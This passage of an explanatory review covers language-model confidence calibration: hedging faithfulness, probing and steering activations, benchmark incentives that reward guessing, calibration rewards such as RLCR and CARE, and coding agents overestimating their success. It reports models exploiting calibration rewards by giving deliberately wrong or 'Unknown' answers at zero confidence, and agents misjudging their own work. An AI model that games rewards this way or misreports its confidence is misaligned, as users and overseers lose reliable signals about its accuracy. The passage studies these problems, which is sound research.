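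These estimates gave different results for the same reasoning. Across individual steps, assertiveness had a rank correlation of 0.45 with DeepConf, 0.21 with RCC and 0.16 with resampling. The small DeepSeek model scored as more faithful than the larger QwQ-32B with DeepConf and RCC, but slightly less faithful with resampling.

Part of the disagreement in the faithfulness scores may come from how confidence is scaled. The raw DeepConf figure has no fixed maximum, so the researchers divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1. If they had divided by 10, a step with a confidence of 0.9 would have had a confidence of 0.72, and its faithfulness score would have changed without any change in the model. The rank correlations depend much less on this choice, which makes them better evidence. They suggest that a model may have several internal signals of uncertainty and no single internal estimate that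 its words should match.

Gani and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level science questions, the assertiveness of Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 0.80 to 0.46, and its typical response became about nine times as long. But its internal confidence, as estimated by RCC, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89, and the faithfulness score based on that estimate fell from 0.82 to 0.53. A Qwen model changed in the same way. The researchers conclude that this training made the models sound more cautious without making the caution faithful.

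Another explanation is that hesitant phrases in this kind of text don't necessarily express doubt about the answer. "Wait, let me check that" may begin a routine check that the model learned from its training examples, but the judge model would still score it as unassertive. Either way, such phrases are weak evidence that the model is likely to be wrong.

The effect also depends on training. Qwen3-8B, also a reasoning model, had very high token-based confidence but hesitant wording, and scored 0.55 for faithfulness on Humanity's Last Exam. A version of the same base model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning sounded more assertive, had lower token-based confidence, and scored 0.79. Prompts that asked for more faithful wording raised accuracy but left the average faithfulness score almost unchanged.

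### Reading and changing the internal signal

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for an internal estimate of accuracy in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tried to make the models' stated confidence match it.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers that researchers fit to predict something they already know:

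estimate = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Miao and Ungar had a model answer each question 50 times to measure its success rate. They fitted a probe to predict that rate from the activations at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. After they grouped questions with similar success rates, the probe's output for Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of 0.80 with those rates. They fitted another probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only for a number.

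The weights of a probe define a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For the accuracy and stated-confidence probes, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. This is only weak evidence that the probes use different information, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost at right angles. In a more convincing test, the researchers found ten directions that predicted accuracy and removed all of them from the activations. The stated-confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. When they removed the ten directions for stated confidence instead, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. Most of the information that predicts the model's stated confidence is therefore separate from the information that predicts its accuracy.

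A probe shows only that activations and an outcome go together. To find out whether a direction influences what the model writes, researchers can use steering, which means changing the activations while the model is generating text. Miao and Ungar asked for confidence under 11 versions of a prompt, one of which told the model that it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities. For each question, they took the average activations when the model stated more than 75% confidence and subtracted the average when it stated less than 25%. Averaging these differences over many questions gave a steering vector v, which they added to the activations with a chosen strength α:

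h′ = h + αv

Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 45% on a set of mathematics problems. Steering at a strength of −0.75 lowered this to 18%, and +0.75 raised it to 86%. Steering vectors made from mathematics problems also changed confidence on trivia and general-knowledge questions, though much less for Qwen than for the other two models.

The researchers then used the probe to predict the model's chance of success on each new problem, and chose the steering strength that would, on average, make the model state that figure. For each problem, they averaged the figures stated in 50 steered replies and compared the result with the model's success rate over 50 separate attempts.

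| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

Miao and Ungar describe poor stated confidence as "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". Their experiment shows that the activations contain useful information about accuracy and that the usual stated confidence reflects little of it. It doesn't show that the model assessed itself and then misreported the result. The researchers fitted the probe using marked answers, which the model doesn't have when it replies. The probe may also respond to features that make a question hard, such as its topic, which aren't evidence of how the model assesses its own ability. Fitting a probe to a different model's activations would be one way to check this. If that probe predicted the first model's success equally well, the signal would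 be mostly about the questions.

Steering doesn't show that a model "knows" when it is wrong, either. The researchers already had a calibrated figure from the probe and could have shown it to the user directly. Steering made the model state that figure, but the researchers, not the model, extracted it and chose to use it. This distinction may not matter to a developer who only wants better confidence figures.

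The researchers also claim that reasoning damages stated confidence. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the direction separating high from low confidence was weakly aligned with the one separating high from low accuracy, with a cosine as high as 0.26. When the prompt asked for both confidence and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. But the second prompt asked for the confidence first, and the researchers say they always took activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned about the problem. The reversal therefore seems to come from the request to do both tasks, and it isn't evidence of what happens after a model has worked through a problem.

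### What readers infer

Even a good internal signal is of little use to readers if the text doesn't convey it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that signal reaches readers. They showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them how likely the answer was to be correct. In the main experiments, 301 people each judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a GPT-4o model answered trivia questions. The participants never saw the models' token confidence.

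When readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had a much higher ECE than token confidence did. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right. Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for token confidence. Readers who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% did no better. Their ECE for GPT-3.5's answers was 0.289, compared with 0.292 for other readers.

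The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation. The researchers picked questions that covered low and high token confidence about evenly, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Readers who knew roughly how often a chatbot is right on more typical questions could have guessed too high on these. That wouldn't explain why readers were so poor at ranking the answers.

In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that said they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", regardless of their token confidence. Readers thought answers were more likely to be correct when the wording was more confident. The explanations also came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. Readers trusted longer explanations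 more, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest.

Asking a model to sound unsure can also lead it to give a false reason for doubt. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together, and the model correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. In the long "not sure" version, GPT-3.5 added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

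The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched token confidence. They kept only the judgements in which a reader happened to see "not sure" with low token confidence, "somewhat sure" with medium confidence or "sure" with high confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with the ordinary explanations. This is a simulation using existing responses, so it doesn't show how people would react to such a system over time. The models are also several generations old, and the gap may differ in size for current ones.

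Better understanding did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to token confidence helped them recognise doubtful answers, but they didn't know enough to correct them. Accurate wording is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert.

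### The same question on another day

Someone who asks a chatbot a question once can't tell whether it would answer differently the next day. In the project behind *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the answers to 22 questions for consistency over time, factual accuracy and whether the chatbot communicated its uncertainty, among other criteria. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

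Many of the answers were accurate and reliable, but in a handful of cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent. If a chatbot answers a question in the same assured tone on ten days and is right on seven, "probably" would suit its accuracy better than a flat assertion, but only someone who had seen several of the answers could know this. Asking the same question repeatedly roughly measures sampling agreement, although a public chatbot's answers may also change because of new search results or an update by the company.

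Asking a question repeatedly doesn't expose every error, because a chatbot can repeat the same mistake every day in the same confident tone. Full Fact also found chatbots presenting outdated information as current, and describing rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. In a separate analysis of chatbot errors, Full Fact recalled that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv.

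## Why grading rewards guessing, and how models are trained to state uncertainty

Language models often guess when they could say that they don't know. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026; preprint 2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer or asked for context. The researchers argue that common tests encourage such guessing.

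Their explanation begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. A country's capital appears in that text many times, but an ordinary person's birthday may appear only once. In a simplified setting, they prove that the share of such facts a pretrained model gets wrong is at least roughly the share that appears only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline to answer instead, and they use the argument about grading to explain why this has only partly worked.

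### What common benchmarks reward

That argument has three premises. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Developers optimise their models for these benchmarks. Under this scoring, a model should guess even if it has only a 1% chance of being right, because an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while declining scores zero.

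The arithmetic is correct if the score is all that matters. The premise about benchmarks was also largely true in mid-2025, when Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards. Nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, the instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some invented facts.

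It is harder to establish how strongly developers optimise for these scores. Google and OpenAI publish results on many of the same benchmarks when they release models, so they clearly care about the scores. Three of the four researchers have worked at OpenAI, but they give no internal evidence of how a company chooses between versions of a model.

Pressure from benchmarks doesn't settle every decision, as one of their own examples shows. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined almost none. OpenAI later released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy of 16.0%. That model got 20.8% wrong and declined the other 63.2%.

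The incentive to guess can also come from training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, software scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For models that reason at length, the standard reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a model therefore gets the same score for declining to answer as for answering wrongly. They cite AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models decline to answer when they should and found that training for reasoning often made them worse at this.

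Right-or-wrong grading rewards models for answering, but not for stating high confidence. If 1912 is correct, a model that replies "my best guess is 1912, but I'm only 10% sure" gets the same point as one that claims certainty. This grading therefore explains why models guess, but not why they sometimes say they are 95% sure.

Damani and colleagues' experiments illustrate this gap in the argument. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on reading questions with the right-or-wrong reward, and asked for its confidence only after training. The trained model was right 63% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, exactly the scores it would get by stating 100% confidence every time. The reward could not have favoured high confidence figures, because the model stated no confidence during training. Before training, the model was already very overconfident, with an accuracy of 40%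 and an ECE of 0.53.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question. If the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold t, the penalty for an error should be t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one with a 70% chance expects to lose 0.2. Giving t points for declining, with no deduction for errors, creates the same incentive.

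Exams for people have long used such penalties. A language model can be told a different penalty for each question, and the researchers call a question that includes its scoring rule an "open rubric". When they told GPT-5-mini that only right answers counted, it declined 1.5% of the SimpleQA questions, and its accuracy across all questions rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. GPT-5-mini had been right on 43% of the questions it originally chose to answer. Only about 9% of its additional answers were right, so the questions it had originally declined were mostly ones it would have gotten wrong.

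The researchers also tested whether the scoring rule affects the case for a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and declines unless the answers agree. Each cell in the table gives the score per question without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
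| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With ordinary grading, the safeguard lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics remove this conflict, but the third column is weak evidence for that because its gain comes from a different procedure. When only right answers counted, they changed the safeguard so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.

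Stating the rule did raise Grok 4's score, from 0.02 to 0.22 with a penalty of 1 and no safeguard. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to decline every question. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although it had been told to answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be right. The models' choices about when to answer are therefore evidence of overconfidence, separate from any percentage they state.

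Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state a threshold. A model could handle open rubrics well and still guess too readily when a user asks a question without one.

### Current scores on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the test of factual recall mentioned earlier, puts a fixed penalty on errors. Each model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it gets wrong. A wrong answer therefore has a penalty of 1, while declining to answer leaves the score unchanged, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The 3,000 questions cover business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences.

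Scores have risen quickly since Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test on 16 November 2025. At launch, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67, even though the October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy.

Claude Fable 5.2 also has the highest accuracy, 79%. Together with its net score, this implies that it gets about 12% of questions wrong and leaves about 9% without a full answer. Artificial Analysis defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all questions not answered correctly, which for this model would be about 57%. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, but a low rate alone can be misleading, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and a net score of zero.

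Artificial Analysis also includes the test, AA-Omniscience, in its Intelligence Index, a widely used overall ranking of models. Accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination another 5%, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The index is therefore an exception to the premise that headline scores ignore wrong guesses.

However, the formula can lower a model's score when the model improves. Suppose a model gets 79% of questions right, gets 12% wrong and declines 9%. An improved version correctly answers some of the questions it used to decline, so it gets 80% right, still gets 12% wrong and declines 8%. The one-point rise in accuracy adds 0.10 to the index. But the hallucination rate, which is the share of failures that are wrong answers, rises from 57% (12 out of 21) to 60% (12 out of 20), and this subtracts 0.14. The improved model's index score therefore falls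 by 0.04, although its net score rises as it should.

### A reward for accuracy and calibration together

Penalties for errors teach a model when to answer, but many users also want a probability. Damani and colleagues trained models to give one with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence r. Its reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the Brier penalty:

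reward = y − (r − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The earlier proof that the Brier score is proper gives an expected penalty of (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The expected reward is therefore

p − (r − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (r − p)².

This is highest when r = p, so the model scores best by reporting its confidence honestly. An honest report gets p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

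The reward for correctness is needed because a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. With the Brier penalty alone, those answers earn a reward of 0, while an honest attempt with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is lower unless the model is certain.

A logarithmic penalty can make deliberate errors pay even when correctness earns a point. The expected reward for an honest report is then

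p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The table compares the expected rewards for an honest attempt. In every column, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Brier penalty alone | Correctness and logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.16 | −0.30 |

In the last column, a deliberately wrong answer scores better on average when the chance of being right is below about 65%. A larger reward for correctness lowers this threshold but can't remove it. An answer with a small chance p of being right has an expected penalty that includes −p ln p, while its expected reward for correctness is p times a fixed amount. Since −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero, the penalty eventually exceeds the reward. RLCR avoids the problem because the Brier penalty can't exceed 1.

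In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models do learn to exploit such rewards. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on several sets of questions. With either the Brier or the logarithmic penalty alone, accuracy fell almost to zero on every set. With correctness plus the logarithmic penalty, the results varied. On reading questions with some of the source material removed, the model got 20% of the easy questions and 2% of the hard ones right, compared with 63% and 21% after training on correctness alone. It got almost nothing right on one set of mathematics problems, but its accuracy dropped only slightly on another.

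Some of the exploiting replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. In Kalai and colleagues' terms this is declining, which can be the right choice, but the model declined many easy questions that it could have answered. RLCR's reward did not cause this on the reading questions, but doubling its Brier penalty did. With the doubled penalty, a model that has a chance p of being right and honestly reports p as its confidence has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%.

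Tan and colleagues also prove that the error-penalising exams of Kalai and colleagues and rewards like RLCR's belong to one mathematical family. In one version of the exam, declining earns t points, so compared with declining, a right answer gains 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. If a model takes this exam at every threshold t from 0 to 1 and answers whenever its stated confidence r is above t, its gains and losses add up, after doubling, to 2r − r² for a right answer and −r² for a wrong one. These are exactly RLCR's rewards, as *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) writes them, so RLCR gives equal weight to every threshold.

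### Results inside and outside the training domain

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA reading test, removing some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions were hard or impossible to answer from the text. They tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
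|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, confidence from a separate model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA, reducing it to 0.03 with little loss of accuracy. That low figure partly reflects calibration to the marking rule, which accepted only exact text, so the model may have learned to expect low marks on questions with several acceptable answers. On the other datasets, the ECE was seven times as large, although still about half the untrained model's. When the model was sampled several times on one question from the unfamiliar datasets, its confidence in the different answers often added up to more than 100%, even though only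 one could be right.

RLCR had less of an advantage when the training questions were mathematical. Its ECE on mathematics was 0.10, the same as for a separate model trained to judge the answers, but the separate model was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). On other subjects, RLCR's ECE was 0.25. Giving the model worked examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR training reduced this to 0.18, but accuracy on those subjects fell from 51% to 44%.

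The RLCR reward improved calibration much more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty did. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

Other researchers have found a larger drop in accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three open models on mathematics. Compared with correctness-only training, RLCR lowered accuracy on mathematics by 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, less than 1 point for Qwen3-8B, and 7 points for a Llama model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The proof shows only that the best possible policy for RLCR loses no accuracy, and training may not find that policy.

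### What trained confidence tracks

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated why trained confidence is less reliable on unfamiliar questions. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The prediction came from a linear probe on each model's internal activations, not from a number the model stated. On held-out topics, confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence.

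In this study, accuracy is the probability the model gave to the right option, and consistency is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 if it spreads it evenly. A model that gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has an accuracy of 0.01 but a consistency of 0.88. A figure that tracks consistency will be high on this question, so the user will get no warning that the answer is wrong.

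On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, trained confidence followed accuracy. One model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions about topics missing from its training, the same base model's confidence correlated more with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model gave high confidence on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science and medicine, their confidence also switched to following consistency. The further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

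Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learn how concentrated their own answers are, which helps on any subject, and how well they do on particular kinds of question, which helps only on questions similar to the training data. If so, confident errors on new subjects may be impossible to detect from inside the model, because a false belief can look the same there as a true one.

The evidence for this is limited because the models were small, answered without reasoning, and learned from their measured accuracy, not from a reward like RLCR's. A model that reasons may notice a contradiction that it would miss when answering directly. Still, the finding is consistent with the trivia experiment described earlier, in which models often repeated a mistake every time they answered. It is also a reason to test trained confidence on unfamiliar subjects, especially on questions that a model consistently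 gets wrong.

### Later rewards and their failures

Models trained with RLCR often use only a few confidence values. Wang and colleagues traced this to how the models behaved before training. Three open models gave confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and reinforcement learning can only reward values that a model produces. The researchers prove that how often a model already gives a value limits how strongly training pushes to change that frequency. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

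Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model before RLCR on examples with a wide range of confidence values. Each example's target is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the mark for that answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem in 60% of attempts, its right answers get a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3, which still averages 0.6 across attempts. Adding this step reduced ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects. AUROC improved less, from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on other subjects. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also found that right and wrong answers shared the same few confidence values after RLCR. Its method avoids this problem by reading confidence directly from the model's output probabilities.

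Giving many answers the same confidence is especially harmful for users who can tolerate few errors. If a model gives half its answers its highest confidence, 95%, and 8% of those are wrong, no confidence threshold can keep the error rate among accepted answers below 5%. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) measured the share of answers a user could accept with at most 5% errors. On mathematics, it was 0.8% after RLCR training. RLCR may contribute to this by weighting all thresholds equally, which puts only a twentieth of the weight on thresholds above 95%.

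Their alternative, CARE, pools answers to many questions, ranks them by confidence and finds the lowest confidence threshold that keeps errors within a chosen limit. It then rewards the model when right answers fall above the threshold and wrong answers fall below it, and the reward grows with distance from the threshold. Additional rewards encourage the model to use many different confidence scores. With CARE, users could accept 42.4% of the mathematics answers. On other subjects, the share they could accept rose from 4.9% to 15.9%, but accuracy fell from 56.6% to 53.6%.

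CARE does not train its confidence scores to be probabilities. If the thresholds are held fixed, its main reward is highest when the model states a confidence of 1 for any answer more likely right than wrong, and 0 for any other answer. Only the additional rewards for variety discourage these extremes. The scores may rank answers well, but they would have to be recalibrated before "80%" could be read literally.

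With Lee and Lee's own method, RL-ARC, a model states its confidence in its reasoning separately from its confidence in its answer. Training penalises a difference between the two when the answer is right, and high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Outside mathematics, the three models had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.19 with RL-ARC, compared with 0.20 to 0.28 with RLCR. On mathematics, RL-ARC also recovered most of the accuracy that the Qwen2.5 and Llama models had lost with RLCR.

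Some of the calibration gain may come from a general push towards stating lower confidence, because the extra penalties make the reward no longer proper. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model maximises its expected reward by stating 40% confidence. This push helps when models are overconfident, as they were on the unfamiliar subjects, but it would make an already calibrated model underconfident. For two of the three models, AUROC on those subjects didn't improve.

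Lower confidence also explains much of the improvement in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), which tested four calibration rewards on an agent with 7 billion parameters. The rewards cut its ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. But the success rate, measured over all steps, was only 5.7%, and average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8.2% and 16.3%, so the agent had mostly learned to report low confidence. Its ability to tell success from failure early in a task improved much less. AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a version rewarded only for using the right format.

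## Whether agents can predict their own success

An agent can be right at most of its steps and still fail the task. The person who assigned the work therefore needs the probability that the whole task will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, write this as

P(the agent succeeds at the task | I),

where I is the information available at the time of the forecast. Before the attempt, I contains only the task and whatever the agent can read, and the forecast helps a user decide whether to assign the task at all. During the attempt, it also contains the work so far, and a low forecast is a reason to stop or to call in a person. Afterwards it contains the finished work, and the user has to decide whether to accept it. The outcome is the same each time, success or failure of the whole task, so testers can use the same scores as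 for single questions.

### From steps to whole tasks

High confidence in each step of a task doesn't justify high confidence in the whole task. If a task takes 20 steps, each with an independent 97% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. For a 90% chance of completing the task, each step would need a success rate of about 99.5%.

Real steps are rarely independent. Suppose each of the 20 steps still fails in 3% of runs, but always in the same runs, perhaps because the agent misread the request at the start. Then 97% of runs succeed. If instead no run contains more than one failure, 60% of runs fail and only 40% succeed. A confidence of 97% in each step would be perfectly calibrated in both cases. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use two steps that depend on the same coin toss to prove that calibrated confidence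 in each step is not enough to determine how often whole runs succeed.

Multiplication does work with a different set of probabilities. If λₜ is the chance that step t fails when every earlier step has succeeded, the chance of finishing without a failure is

R = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_T),

however the steps depend on each other. But estimating λₜ for a late step takes many runs that got that far without an error, and these become scarce in long tasks.

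The formula also assumes that one failed step ruins the task, but agents often repair their errors, for example by correcting a command after an error message. If the agent with 20 independent steps repaired two thirds of its failures, each step would have only a 1% chance of ruining the task, and about 82% of runs would succeed.

Lin, Lan and colleagues measured the dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. In both models they tested, a step was more likely to succeed if all the earlier ones had. Multiplying the steps' average success rates therefore underestimated the chance that every step would succeed. This kind of dependence can't explain why agents overestimate their chances, so the cause has to be in the confidence figures.

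### Which runs a checkpoint covers

Comparing forecasts from different points in a run is also difficult, because the runs still going at a later step are not a representative sample of those that started. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, take fewer than ten steps and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half are hard, take more than ten steps and succeed 30% of the time. An agent that always forecasts a 60% chance of success is calibrated at the first step. By step 11 only the hard tasks remain, so its forecast is 30 points too high.

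Lin, Lan and colleagues therefore measure calibration separately at each checkpoint, using only the runs that reach it, and recommend reporting how many runs reached it. In their experiments, with four models and up to 50 steps, pooling the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs.

The length of a run also helps predict its outcome. In the ALFWorld experiments of *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, the agent succeeded in about 20% of its runs, but only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs went on much longer. A forecast that simply lowered the chance of success at every step would rank those steps quite well without using any information about the task. Lin, Lan and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

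### One hundred coding tasks

Kaddour and colleagues collected forecasts of success before, during and after agents attempted the same tasks. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents change real software and automated tests check whether the changes work. The required changes average 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and for each model, a separate agent built on that model made the forecasts. The forecasting agent could read and search the code but not run it, so it never saw test results.

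For forecasts during the work, it received the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps in a run. Setting checkpoints by percentage keeps every run in the sample at each one, although someone watching a live run wouldn't know its final length. For forecasts after the work, it received the finished change with either an ordinary request to review it or an instruction to look for bugs first. Each table cell gives the average forecast, then the AUROC.

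| Time of forecast | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| After 25% of steps | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| After 50% of steps | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| After 75% of steps | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| After the work, ordinary review | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
| After the work, bug-finding review | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |
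| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The overconfidence is far too large to be chance. With 100 tasks, a measured success rate of 35% is compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 45%, but GPT-5.2 Codex predicted 73% after the work. The forecasts also scored worse than a constant forecast would have. Stating 35% for every task would have given GPT-5.2 Codex a Brier score of 0.23, compared with 0.40 for its ordinary reviews. Gemini's best score with any prompt, before or after the work, was 0.51, while always stating 22% would have scored 0.17.

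The evidence on ranking is much weaker, because there were only 22 to 35 successes per model. Kaddour and colleagues report that all three models ranked tasks better before the work than in an ordinary review afterwards, despite having less information. But the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's intervals overlap just as much. Even if the models were independent, all three would do better beforehand by chance one time in eight, and these three worked on the same tasks.

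One of their cases shows how the effect could arise. The task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work, the agent forecast a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was that it might not know the setting's exact name in the underlying software. After reading a plausible-looking change, it raised the forecast to 82%, but the change failed. The researchers suggest that seeing a coherent solution draws attention away from how hard the task is.

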